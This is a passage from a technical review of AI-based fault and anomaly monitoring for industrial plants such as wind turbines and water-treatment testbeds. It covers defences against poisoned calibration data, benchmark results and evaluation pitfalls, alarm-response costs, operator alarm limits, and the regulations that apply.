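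Ozbek and colleagues point out that missing labels, misaligned timestamps and careless merging of files can cause the same contamination without an attacker. They set every threshold with clean, labelled data, so the losses could be larger in a plant where these errors also affect the calibration set.

### Protecting the calibration set

A few bad calibration scores can greatly change a conformal threshold. With 1,000 scores and *α* = 1%, the threshold is the 991st smallest. If ten of the scores come from unnoticed faults and are higher than all the healthy ones, the threshold rises to the lowest of those ten. The monitor then misses every fault with a lower score.

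Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, prove that the false-alarm rate stays at or below *α* when faulty data contaminate the calibration set, if the faulty data tend to score higher than the healthy data. However, the contamination makes the detector miss more outliers. In tests on six sets of images with 3% contamination and *α* = 1%, the actual false-alarm rate was 0.5%, and the detector would have caught 55% more of the unusual images with a clean calibration set.

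Their remedy is to have a person check the 50 highest scores and remove only the confirmed outliers. This recovered nearly all the lost detections and kept the false-alarm rate at 1%. Automatically deleting the highest scores raised the rate to 2.7%, because it also removed healthy data. But these results assume that nobody chose the bad data deliberately. If an attacker adds records with unusually low scores, the threshold can fall and cause needless alarms, and checking the highest scores won't find those records.

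*Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning* (Scholten and Günnemann, 2024) gives a guarantee against deliberate changes to the data. The software divides the calibration data into separate parts, calculates a prediction set from each, and keeps the classes that appear in enough of the sets. Changing one record can affect only one part, or two if the change moves the record to another part. With 22 parts, the method guaranteed for 93% of test images that an attacker who added, deleted or relabelled up to four records couldn't remove any class from the final set.

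Protection against corrupted training data was weaker and required larger prediction sets. With 100 classifiers, each trained on a separate part of the data, the guarantee covered 34% of images when four records were corrupted. The sets contained an average of 3.2 of the ten classes, compared with 0.94 in the calibration test.

With *k* parts of equal size, the method also needs at least *k*(1/*α* − 1) calibration records. For 22 parts and *α* = 0.1%, that is about 22,000 records, or five months of ten-minute averages. Protection against four bad records would cover only 40 minutes of false data from one signal. The method may be more useful if each record summarises a whole day or a whole machine.

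### Limiting how far recalibration can move a threshold

An attacker can use recalibration to change the threshold gradually. Kloft and Laskov analysed a simple detector that measures how far new data are from the average of past data and keeps updating that average. If the average includes only a fixed number of recent observations, the amount of false data needed to move it grows in proportion to how far it is moved. If it includes all past observations, the amount grows exponentially, but the detector also adapts much more slowly to legitimate changes, such as a new season.

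Kloft and Laskov also proved that an attacker can move the detector only a limited distance if false data make up a small enough share of the updates, or if the false-alarm rate can't exceed a fixed limit. A limit on false alarms helps because moving the average away from normal data makes the detector reject more genuine readings. Operators can therefore stop automatic updates when false alarms rise unexpectedly. They tested this on web traffic. A plant would need to find out what share of its data one intruder could control.

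A cap on the threshold gives a simpler guarantee that any residual above the cap will raise an alarm. It also limits how much of a slow fault the threshold can absorb. The cap has to apply to the total change since an engineer last approved the threshold, because a limit of 0.1 °C a day would still let the threshold rise by 36 °C in a year. The drawback, as with slow faults, is more false alarms after a harmless change.

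A frozen reference set of healthy data helps against attackers only if they can't edit it. A plant can keep a read-only copy on a separate system, along with the model and its settings. This protects the data from later changes, but doesn't show that the data were correct when the plant recorded them. An engineer therefore has to check the sensors as well as the machine before adding new data to the reference set.

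## What do tests on real plant data show?

Most operators keep their sensor records private, so researchers test monitors on a few public data sets. One contains real wind-turbine faults, and three others come from industrial-control testbeds, where researchers staged attacks on the equipment.

### The main data sets

*CARE to Compare* (Gück, Roelofs and Faulstich, 2024) presents records from 36 wind turbines, five at an onshore farm in Portugal and 31 at two offshore farms in Germany. The records cover 89 turbine-years and form 95 cases, each with a year of training data followed by 4 to 98 days of test data. The test data lead up to a fault in 44 cases, and the turbine stays healthy in the other 51.

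The year of training data covers each season once. The researchers shifted the dates to hide the farms' identities, so every case starts in 2022. This preserves the time of year but not the order of the years, so researchers can't use CARE to test whether a monitor still works several years later.

SWaT is a small working water-treatment plant with 51 sensors and actuators. Its best-known recording, from 2015, has seven days of normal operation and four days with 41 attacks. WADI is a scaled-down city water network. *Two-phase Dual COPOD Method for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control System* (2023) describes 14 days of normal WADI data and two days with 15 attacks. HAI is a hardware-in-the-loop testbed for power generation, where real controllers run partly simulated equipment.

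These recordings are too short to show seasonal changes, but conditions still shift within them. *DAICS* (2020) found that one of SWaT's water-quality sensors, AIT201, read between 251 and 272 microsiemens per centimetre in the training data and between 168 and 267 in the test data. WADI has similar shifts. Plant conditions also changed between SWaT's 2015 recording and later ones, but almost none of the papers reviewed in *A Survey on Industrial Control System Testbeds and Datasets for Security Research* (2021) state which version they used.

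### The four parts of the CARE score

Gück and colleagues designed a score that runs from 0 to 1 and combines four measures:

- Coverage is the average F0.5 over the fault cases, where F0.5 = 1.25·TP / (1.25·TP + 0.25·FN + FP). TP is the number of faulty readings with an alarm, FN the number without one, and FP the number of false alarms. One false alarm counts as much as four missed readings.
- Accuracy is the share of readings in healthy cases that raise no alarm.
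- Reliability is F0.5 again, but for whole cases. A counter rises by one with each alarm and falls by one with each quiet reading, though never below zero. If it reaches 72, which takes at least 12 hours, the case counts as a reported fault.
- Earliness is the share of a fault period's readings that raise an alarm, with less weight on those in the second half.

The overall score is

CARE = (coverage + reliability + earliness + 2 · accuracy) / 5

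A monitor that finds no faults scores zero, and one with an accuracy below 0.5 receives that accuracy as its score. In Gück and colleagues' own test, an autoencoder scored 0.66, while flipping a coin for every reading scored 0.5.

### Thresholds set in time order

Liu, Chen and Wang (2026), in *Chronologically calibrated PCA for wind-turbine SCADA health monitoring*, used a later version of CARE with 45 fault cases and 50 healthy ones. They chose their method and settings on 23 development turbines (58 cases) and held back 13 others (37 cases) until those choices were final.

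For each case, the software fitted principal component analysis (PCA) to up to 12,000 ten-minute readings of normal operation. It then used up to 6,000 later readings to set the threshold and ran the monitor on the test data that followed. The best choice on the development turbines was a single conformal threshold with *α* = 0.005, so about 0.5% of healthy readings should have raised an alarm.

On the locked turbines, the false alarm rate averaged 13.5%, or 27 times the target. Each turbine would have about 19 false alarms a day, compared with fewer than one at the target rate. Under the 12-hour rule, the monitor reported a fault in four of 19 healthy cases and missed 13 of 18 faults. If the cases were independent, the 95% confidence intervals would be 6% to 46% for the rate of falsely reported faults and 47% to 90% for the rate of missed faults. Some cases share a turbine, so the real uncertainty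 is larger.

The results also differed greatly between wind farms:

| Wind farm | Healthy readings with an alarm | Healthy cases reported as faults | Faults found |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (Portugal) | 0.1% | 0 of 3 | 0 of 5 |
| B (Germany) | 1.3% | 0 of 3 | 1 of 2 |
| C (Germany) | 19.4% | 4 of 13 | 4 of 11 |

The short training blocks may explain some of the excess alarms. At one reading every ten minutes, the 12,000 readings used for training cover 83 days, and the 6,000 used to set the threshold cover 42. For a test starting in January, the model would train on data from late July to mid-October, and its threshold would be based on data up to the end of November, even though the dataset covers a full year.

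The labels may partly explain the missed faults at Farm A. Gück and colleagues had only a fault log for that farm, so they labeled the 14 days before each fault as abnormal. Fraunhofer IEE's *Wind Turbine SCADA Data For Early Fault Detection* (2025) says researchers can ignore those labels when scoring fault cases. Liu, Chen and Wang scored only readings labeled as normal, which would exclude the two weeks before each fault, when it is probably easiest to detect.

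The monitor's CARE-style score was 0.506, with a 95% interval of 0.378 to 0.632. The table compares it with some of the alternatives tried on the same locked turbines.

| Method | Score | Faults found (of 18) | Healthy cases reported as faults (of 19) | Healthy readings with an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA, conformal threshold | 0.506 | 5 | 4 | 13.5% |
| PCA, ordinary quantile | 0.506 | 5 | 4 | 13.5% |
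| PCA, threshold from its training data | 0.420 | 13 | 12 | 58.0% |
| PCA, separate thresholds by wind and power | 0.517 | 8 | 8 | 18.6% |
| Isolation forest, standard setting | 0.252 | 13 | 17 | 74.8% |
| Isolation forest, tuned on development turbines | 0.542 | 12 | 9 | 35.0% |
| Temperature and power models | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.8% |
| Equal mix of three scores | 0.447 | 1 | 2 | 3.7% |

The chosen monitor clearly beat the standard isolation forest, by 0.249 (95% interval 0.026 to 0.466). The data don't show whether it is better or worse than the tuned isolation forest, which found more than twice as many faults but also raised more than twice as many false alarms. To choose between these two, an operator would need to know how much harm a missed fault and a false alarm each cause.

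The last row shows how much a monitor can score on CARE while raising few alarms. That monitor found one fault in 18, yet it scored 0.447, of which 0.385 came from accuracy.

The study is a preprint. Two referees commented on it in September 2026, and a revised version is under review for the journal *Wind Energy Science*.

### Why the conformal rule changed nothing

Ordinary quantiles produced the same alerts as the conformal rule because the calibration sets were large. With 6,000 scores and *α* = 0.005, the conformal threshold is the 5,971st smallest score. An ordinary 99.5% quantile is the 5,970th or 5,971st, depending on how the software rounds. If the two differ, only about one healthy reading in 6,000 would fall between them, assuming the data are exchangeable.

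Calibrating on separate data made a much larger difference. When Liu, Chen and Wang set the threshold on the readings they had used to fit the model, 58% of healthy readings raised an alarm, compared with 13.5% when they set it on later readings.

### A water-plant monitor two years later

Koistinen and colleagues' March 2026 study, revised in June, used SWaT recordings from several years. Their graph neural network treats each sensor or actuator as a node and learns which ones influence one another. It reconstructs the readings every ten seconds, and the average error is the score *sₜ*. The conformal threshold applies to increases in that score:

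cₜ = max(0, sₜ − sₜ₋₁)

An alarm therefore sounds when the error jumps, then stops while the error stays high. Koistinen and colleagues set *α* to 0.001 and compared the result with a threshold chosen to give the best F1:

| Threshold | F1 | False-alarm rate per healthy reading | Attacks found (of 41) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best F1 | 0.77 | 0.4% | 15 |
| Conformal, on increases | 0.03 | 0.1% | 20 |

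The conformal threshold found more attacks with fewer false alarms, but its F1 was close to zero because every reading without an alarm during an attack counts as a miss. One alarm at the start of an attack may be enough for an operator. F1 also depends heavily on a single long attack, which makes up more than 40% of the attack readings by one of the paper's estimates and about 60% by another. A plain autoencoder got an F1 of 0.72 but found only five attacks.

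Counting detected attacks can be misleading because some detections are luck. The network pointed to a correct component in only 15 of the 20 attacks. A version that used only network traffic detected nine attacks, but the alarms came from the wrong controllers, and the researchers concluded that it had detected the attacks by chance.

The 2015 model's false-alarm rate rose to about 1% on normal data from 2017. This is ten times the target and amounts to three to four false alarms an hour. Many came from AIT201, the sensor whose readings had already shifted within the 2015 recording.

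Resetting the threshold with 2017 data brought the false-alarm rate back down on recordings from 2019, but the monitor could no longer detect attacks well. Retraining the model on 2017 data had the same result. Koistinen and colleagues take this as indirect evidence of concept shift, perhaps from changes to the testbed. Each 2019 recording is only about four hours long and contains five or six attacks on the physical process. At the target rate, each should produce only one or two false alarms, so the recordings are a weak test of whether the rate held.

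### How point adjustment flatters random scores

Many studies use point adjustment, which counts a whole fault period as detected if the monitor flags any reading in it. The reasoning is that one alarm is enough for a person to investigate. But a monitor can easily flag a reading in a long fault by chance, and it then gets credit for the whole period.

Take 1,000 readings, of which 100 in a row are faulty. A random detector flags 5% of all readings, so it typically hits five faulty ones and 45 healthy ones. Its chance of hitting the fault at least once is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%, and point adjustment then raises its five hits to 100. A real detector that recognises the second half of the fault but raises 60 false alarms gains much less:

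| Detector | Faulty readings flagged | False alarms | F1 | F1 after point adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 5 | 45 | 0.07 | 0.82 |
| Real | 50 | 60 | 0.48 | 0.77 |

The random detector now scores higher. *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2022) showed that random scores can rival published methods under this rule. It also found that an untrained model performed about as well as existing methods even without point adjustment.

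*Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) describes two stricter versions. One gives credit only if the alarm comes within a set time of the fault's start, and the other requires the monitor to flag a minimum share of the fault.

*Did We Actually Fix It?* (Lyu, 2026) tested the newer measures on 250 series, most of which had very few anomalous readings. A single run of a random detector rarely reached 90% of the best real detector's score. But researchers can run a detector many times and report only the best result. When scored by AUC, the best of 41 random runs reached that 90% threshold on 60% of the series, compared with 8% when scored by the area under the precision-recall curve. When a series has only one short fault, a random detector's AUC varies widely by luck, while its precision stays near the small share of readings that are faulty.

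A reader can correct a score for chance with a formula that *Toward a Scalable and Adaptive Evaluation Measure for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) gives:

adjusted score = (score − average random score) / (perfect score − average random score)

If CARE scores are rescaled so that the coin-flip score of 0.5 becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 1, the autoencoder's 0.66 becomes 0.32 and Liu, Chen and Wang's 0.506 becomes about 0.01. The second figure is only a rough guide, because the coin-flip score comes from all 95 cases and theirs comes from 37.

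### Flaws in the data and the test

A wrong label can cause a correct alarm to be counted as false. Until a correction in 2025, CARE listed one turbine at Farm A as healthy although it had a damaged gearbox bearing. With 19 healthy test cases, one such error changes the share of falsely reported faults by about five percentage points. It is also uncertain when a fault starts, which affects any measure of detection delay.

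A random split can put parts of the same attack in both the training and test data, besides leaking weather from one to the other. *Ti-iLSTM* (2026) used 30,000 SWaT samples, 13,500 of them from attacks, and split them 70:30 with the same share of attack samples in each part. Unless such a split keeps all the samples from each attack together, the model may only have to recognise attacks it has already seen.

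Choosing the threshold on labelled test data is also common. Lyu describes reporting the best F1 across many thresholds as the standard protocol. Choosing the method on test data can inflate results too. Liu, Chen and Wang reported 0.506 as their main result because they had chosen their method beforehand, although one of their alternatives, based on the three largest sensor deviations, scored 0.544 on the locked turbines.

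Staged and simulated faults may be easier to find than real ones. In SWaT, Koistinen and colleagues' monitor immediately caught an attack that set a water-quality reading to a fixed false value, but missed one in which a false tank level rose by 1 mm every second. Success on a test made mostly of sudden changes is therefore weak evidence of how well a monitor detects slow wear.

### Has anyone checked the promised false-alarm rate?

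A literature search found only two studies that set a target false-alarm rate in advance and then measured the actual rate on later plant data. The actual rate was 27 times the target in the study by Liu, Chen and Wang, and ten times after two years in the study by Koistinen and colleagues.

Neither study tested whole seasons separately or reported false alarms by month. Liu, Chen and Wang held out individual turbines but not whole wind farms. They also fitted a new model to each test turbine's own history, so their results don't show whether a model works on a turbine without such a history. In SWaT, a sensor's readings changed, but nobody replaced a sensor as a planned test.

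### A checklist for reading a claimed result

1. What is the false-alarm rate per machine per month, and does one alarm mean a reading, an event or a day?
2. Did the researchers set a target rate before the test, and how close was the actual rate at each site?
3. Do all the test data come after the training and calibration data? Do they include a season, site or sensor that the model had never seen?
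4. Who chose the threshold and the method, and had they already seen the test results?
5. How many separate faults did the monitor find and miss, on how many machines? "90% detected" could mean nine faults out of ten.
6. Does one long fault account for most of the score?
7. What would a random detector score on the same data, and what would a simple method such as PCA score?
8. Is the result from one run, an average of several, or the best of many?
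9. Were the faults real, staged or simulated, and did they develop slowly or suddenly?
10. Who labelled the data, and which version did the researchers use?

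## What should happen after an alarm?

Plant staff need to decide how they will respond to each kind of alarm before they use a monitor. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) describe a plan for responding to alerts in vehicles, robots and similar systems, which includes immediate actions, a way to assess the alert's impact, and steps to correct the problem. They also note that a system's safety guarantees may not hold outside the conditions it was designed for. An out-of-distribution alarm therefore needs a response even if the machine turns out to be healthy.

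### Responses to three outputs

Take a waterworks pump with a monitored bearing and a standby pump beside it.

| Output | Who acts first | What they check | What the plant runs on meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault alarm in familiar conditions | The control-room operator, then a technician | Second thermometer, vibration, lubrication, recent repairs | The same pump within its fixed limits, or the standby pump if the residual is growing |
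| Out-of-distribution alarm only | A reliability engineer | Maintenance log, replaced sensors, control settings, similar pumps | Fixed limits and manual inspections, with the fault status marked "unknown" |
| Both alarms | The operator and the engineer, with a technician on site the same day | The bearing first, then everything above | The standby pump, or a lower load with fixed limits and frequent manual readings |

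When both alarms go off, returning the pump to a familiar load reduces the stress on it and lets the monitor assess its condition. If the residual stays high, the bearing is probably failing. If the residual disappears, the technician still has to inspect the bearing, because some faults show only at high load.

Manual inspections have to be frequent enough to catch a fault before it causes a failure. If a bearing typically fails two weeks after a technician could first notice the damage, weekly inspections give two chances to find it. If each inspection finds 70% of such faults and the results are independent, both inspections will miss 9% of the faults.

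A simpler model can also serve as a fallback, but not if it depends on the same missing data. Comparing the pump with an identical one at the same load, or calculating its heat balance, is better than fitting a straight line to the old records.

The fallback also needs people who can carry it out. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and agencies from six other countries, recommends training staff to check AI output against other sensors and their own senses. It warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the skills to run equipment manually. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) expect AI to gradually replace human labour in infrastructure, leaving fewer opportunities to intervene in real time. If a plant cuts its inspection rounds because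 the monitor works well, it may have nobody to inspect the equipment when the monitor fails.

The engineer should also set a stricter limit for resuming use of the monitor than for stopping, so that the plant doesn't keep switching back and forth. For example, staff could stop relying on the monitor when its epistemic standard deviation exceeds 5 °C, and start again only after the standard deviation has stayed below 4 °C for a day.

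### How costs set the threshold

Suppose a monitor gives each of 1,000 pumps a score, and ten of the pumps are developing a fault. Healthy scores follow a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Faulty scores average 3, with the same standard deviation. An inspection costs *c* and always prevents the failure, while a faulty pump that nobody inspects fails at a cost of *L*. The break-even fault probability is again *c/L*, so the engineer should inspect pumps with a score above

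t = 1.5 + ⅓ · ln[99 · c / (L − c)]

The 99 is the number of healthy pumps for each faulty one. The total cost in the table includes the inspections that find a fault.

| Inspection | Failure | Best threshold | Needless inspections | Missed faults (of 10) | Total cost | Total cost with a threshold of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| €1,000 | €20,000 | 2.05 | 20 | 1.7 | €62,000 | €106,000 |
| €1,000 | €200,000 | 1.27 | 102 | 0.4 | €194,000 | €1,006,000 |
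| €5,000 | €20,000 | 2.67 | 4 | 3.7 | €124,000 | €132,000 |

The cheapest threshold for the same monitor differs from row to row, and it is never the usual three-sigma limit. In the second row, about nine in ten inspections find nothing, but any threshold that avoided more of these fruitless inspections would cost more overall.

### When abstaining is cheaper than guessing

The monitor can also abstain and leave the decision to an engineer. Suppose the engineer reviews the pump's records for €200, recognises 90% of faults, and needlessly sends 10% of healthy pumps for inspection. With the costs in the first row, the expected cost for a pump with fault probability *p* is:

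- Do nothing: €20,000 · *p*
- Inspect at once: €1,000
- Review first: €300 + €2,800 · *p*

The review is cheapest when *p* is between about 1.7% and 25%. In familiar conditions, a calibrated monitor can apply that range directly. After an out-of-distribution alarm it can't, because its estimate of *p* may be wrong. Suppose it gives 1%, but the engineer thinks the true figure could be 10%:

| True fault probability | Do nothing | Review first | Inspect at once |
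|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | €200 | €328 | €1,000 |
| 10% | €2,000 | €580 | €1,000 |

Accepting the monitor's 1% figure and doing nothing saves €128 if the figure is right, but costs an extra €1,420 if the true figure is 10%. Abstaining is therefore cheaper on average if there is more than about an 8% chance that the higher figure is correct.

This changes when many machines become unfamiliar at once. If a cold spell triggers out-of-distribution alarms on all 1,000 pumps, the reviews cost €200,000 and take 500 hours at half an hour each. The engineer would have to start with the pumps whose failure would do the most damage.

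### How many alarms can an operator handle?

Three documents give widely used targets for alarm rates: EEMUA 191, a guide from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association; the US standard ISA-18.2; and the international standard IEC 62682. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), a guide from a body of the Institution of Chemical Engineers, combines their targets for large plants with a central control room:

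| Measure for one operator's console | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of alarms in ten minutes | about 1 | more than 2 |
| Highest number of alarms in any ten minutes | 10 | more than 20 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | less than 1% | more than 2.5% |
| Stale alarms, which stay on for a long time, such as 24 hours | fewer than 5 (ISA and IEC) or 10 (EEMUA) | more than 20 |

An alarm flood starts when more than ten alarms occur in ten minutes and ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. The EEMUA figures come from the third edition of its guide, *Alarm Systems*. The fourth edition was published in 2024.

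According to the trade magazine Chemical Engineering, the targets are based largely on the practical experience of the companies that helped write the documents. They also have some experimental support. *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (Reising and Montgomery, 2005) cites an analysis of video recordings from simulator training that estimated an operator needs about 49 seconds to respond to an alarm. If alarms should take up no more than 80% of an operator's time, that allows about one a minute, or ten in ten minutes. Chemical Engineering adds that operators can keep up this rate only for short periods, and only if the alarms are simple.

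Reising and Montgomery also collected records from 37 operator consoles at refineries and petrochemical plants. About a third averaged less than one alarm per ten minutes, and about a quarter averaged one to two. None always stayed within the limit of ten, and 24 had more than 100 alarms in at least one ten-minute period. The typical plant was probably worse, because the companies tended to supply data from their better consoles. These records are more than 20 years old, but the Energy Institute's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms* (2016) still noted that meeting the EEMUA targets could mean cutting alarms by a factor of ten.

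An AI monitor's alarms count towards the same limits as all other alarms. A limit of one alarm every ten minutes allows 144 a day. In Liu, Chen and Wang's test, the average turbine had about 19 false alarms a day. If each appeared separately on one console, eight such turbines would exceed the limit with false alarms alone.

Only some out-of-distribution alarms belong on that console. Siemens (2021) explains that under ISA-18.2 an alarm is a signal that requires a timely response, and that engineers shouldn't configure one if the operator doesn't need to respond. An out-of-distribution alarm meets that definition if the operator has to switch pumps or start manual readings. Otherwise the software can send it to the engineer and show the operator only that the fault status is unknown.

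Grouping alarms also helps. If a week of frost makes 31 turbines unfamiliar to the monitoring model, 31 separate alarms would soon become stale, and that number is well above the level that the IChemE Safety Centre's guide rates as poor. One alarm for the wind farm, with a list of the turbines, gives the operator the same information.

### How people respond to false alarms and uncertainty

The IChemE Safety Centre warns that when alarm rates are poor, operators stop believing the alarms and get into the habit of ignoring them. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton measured a similar effect in a 1995 laboratory experiment, *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability*. About 90% of participants matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were true. If half the alarms were true, for example, they responded to about half. The other 10% or so responded to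 nearly all alarms or nearly none.

This could change which threshold is best. In the second row of the cost table, about 9% of alarms are true. If technicians responded to 9% of them at random, they would miss nearly all the faults the monitor had detected, and the total cost would rise from €194,000 to about €1.8 million. With a threshold of 3, about 79% of alarms are true, and responding to 79% of them at random would lead to a total cost of about €1.2 million. The threshold of 3 would then be the cheaper choice, although it is much more expensive when technicians follow up every alarm. Technicians with written work orders may well respond more reliably than people in a laboratory, so a plant should measure how often its own staff follow up alarms before choosing a threshold.

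Showing the probability of a fault might help operators choose which alarms to follow up. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested this idea in *Likelihood alarm displays* (1988). Participants performed a tracking task while watching a set of numbers for a signal, and an alarm indicated how likely the signal was. The researchers concluded that such displays can help people divide their attention between tasks and don't necessarily add to their mental load.

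Neither experiment tested control-room staff with out-of-distribution alarms or with separate figures for aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. A plant could test their effect in its training simulator by giving only some crews this extra information and comparing how quickly each group finds faults, how often it stops healthy equipment, and how many other alarms it misses.

### What official texts ask for

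None of the official texts below limits an AI monitor's rate of false alarms or missed faults. The numerical alarm-management targets limit the operator's workload, whether the alarms are true or false.

In their December 2025 guidance, CISA and its partners ask operators to find out in which states an AI system can fail, what false positives and false negatives to expect, and how the false positives compare with the base rate of true positives. They also ask operators to set thresholds for going back to non-AI systems, for instance when the AI performs too poorly, and to include ways to bypass the AI in their safety and incident plans. The guidance is voluntary, and the agencies leave the threshold values to the operator.

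In the guidance's invented example, a company considers using AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. The company wants to cut downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%, and limits the system to 80% of network bandwidth. It requires only that false alarms be "rare" and give enough context to act on. The only risk it lists is replacing equipment too early, although a missed failure could cost far more.

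CISA and its partners advise operators to update AI models continuously with new plant data, but if nobody checks the machine first, a model can learn to treat a slowly developing fault as normal.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is preparing more specific advice, a profile of its AI risk framework for critical infrastructure. Sheh and Stanley (2026) announced the work in April in *Concept Note*. Their examples of trustworthy AI include plant monitors that are protected against manipulated inputs and checked for changes "outside verified regions of validity", which is close to the purpose of an out-of-distribution alarm. Another example is a system that degrades gracefully and alerts its human supervisors. The note doesn't explain how to verify a region of validity, and it sets no numerical requirements.

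No draft of the profile seems to have appeared by early December 2026. NIST's AI topic page, *Super intelligence* (2017), still listed the concept note after an update in September 2026. NIST (2025) released a preliminary draft of a Cyber AI Profile, but that is a separate document about cybersecurity.

The European Union's AI Act, which is binding, classifies AI as high-risk when it is a safety component in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act's introduction gives systems that monitor water pressure as an example. A monitor that only helps schedule maintenance may fall outside this definition, depending on whether it directly protects people or the infrastructure.

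Under the Act, providers of high-risk systems must manage risks throughout the system's life, design it so that people can override or stop it, and state its accuracy in the instructions for use. The accuracy must suit the system's purpose, but the Act sets no minimum. Companies that use such a system must monitor how it works, assign trained people to oversee it, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk to health or safety. They must also keep the system's logs for at least six months. Providers must report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days of learning about it.

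These high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them when it entered into force in July 2026 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, *The National Law Review*, July 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the infrastructure uses listed above, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, such as machinery.

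In *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), the nuclear regulators of Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States jointly link how much assurance an AI system needs to its degree of autonomy and the consequences if it fails, but they set no numerical limit on its errors. A monitor that only advises maintenance staff would therefore need less evidence than one that could shut down a reactor's coolant pump.
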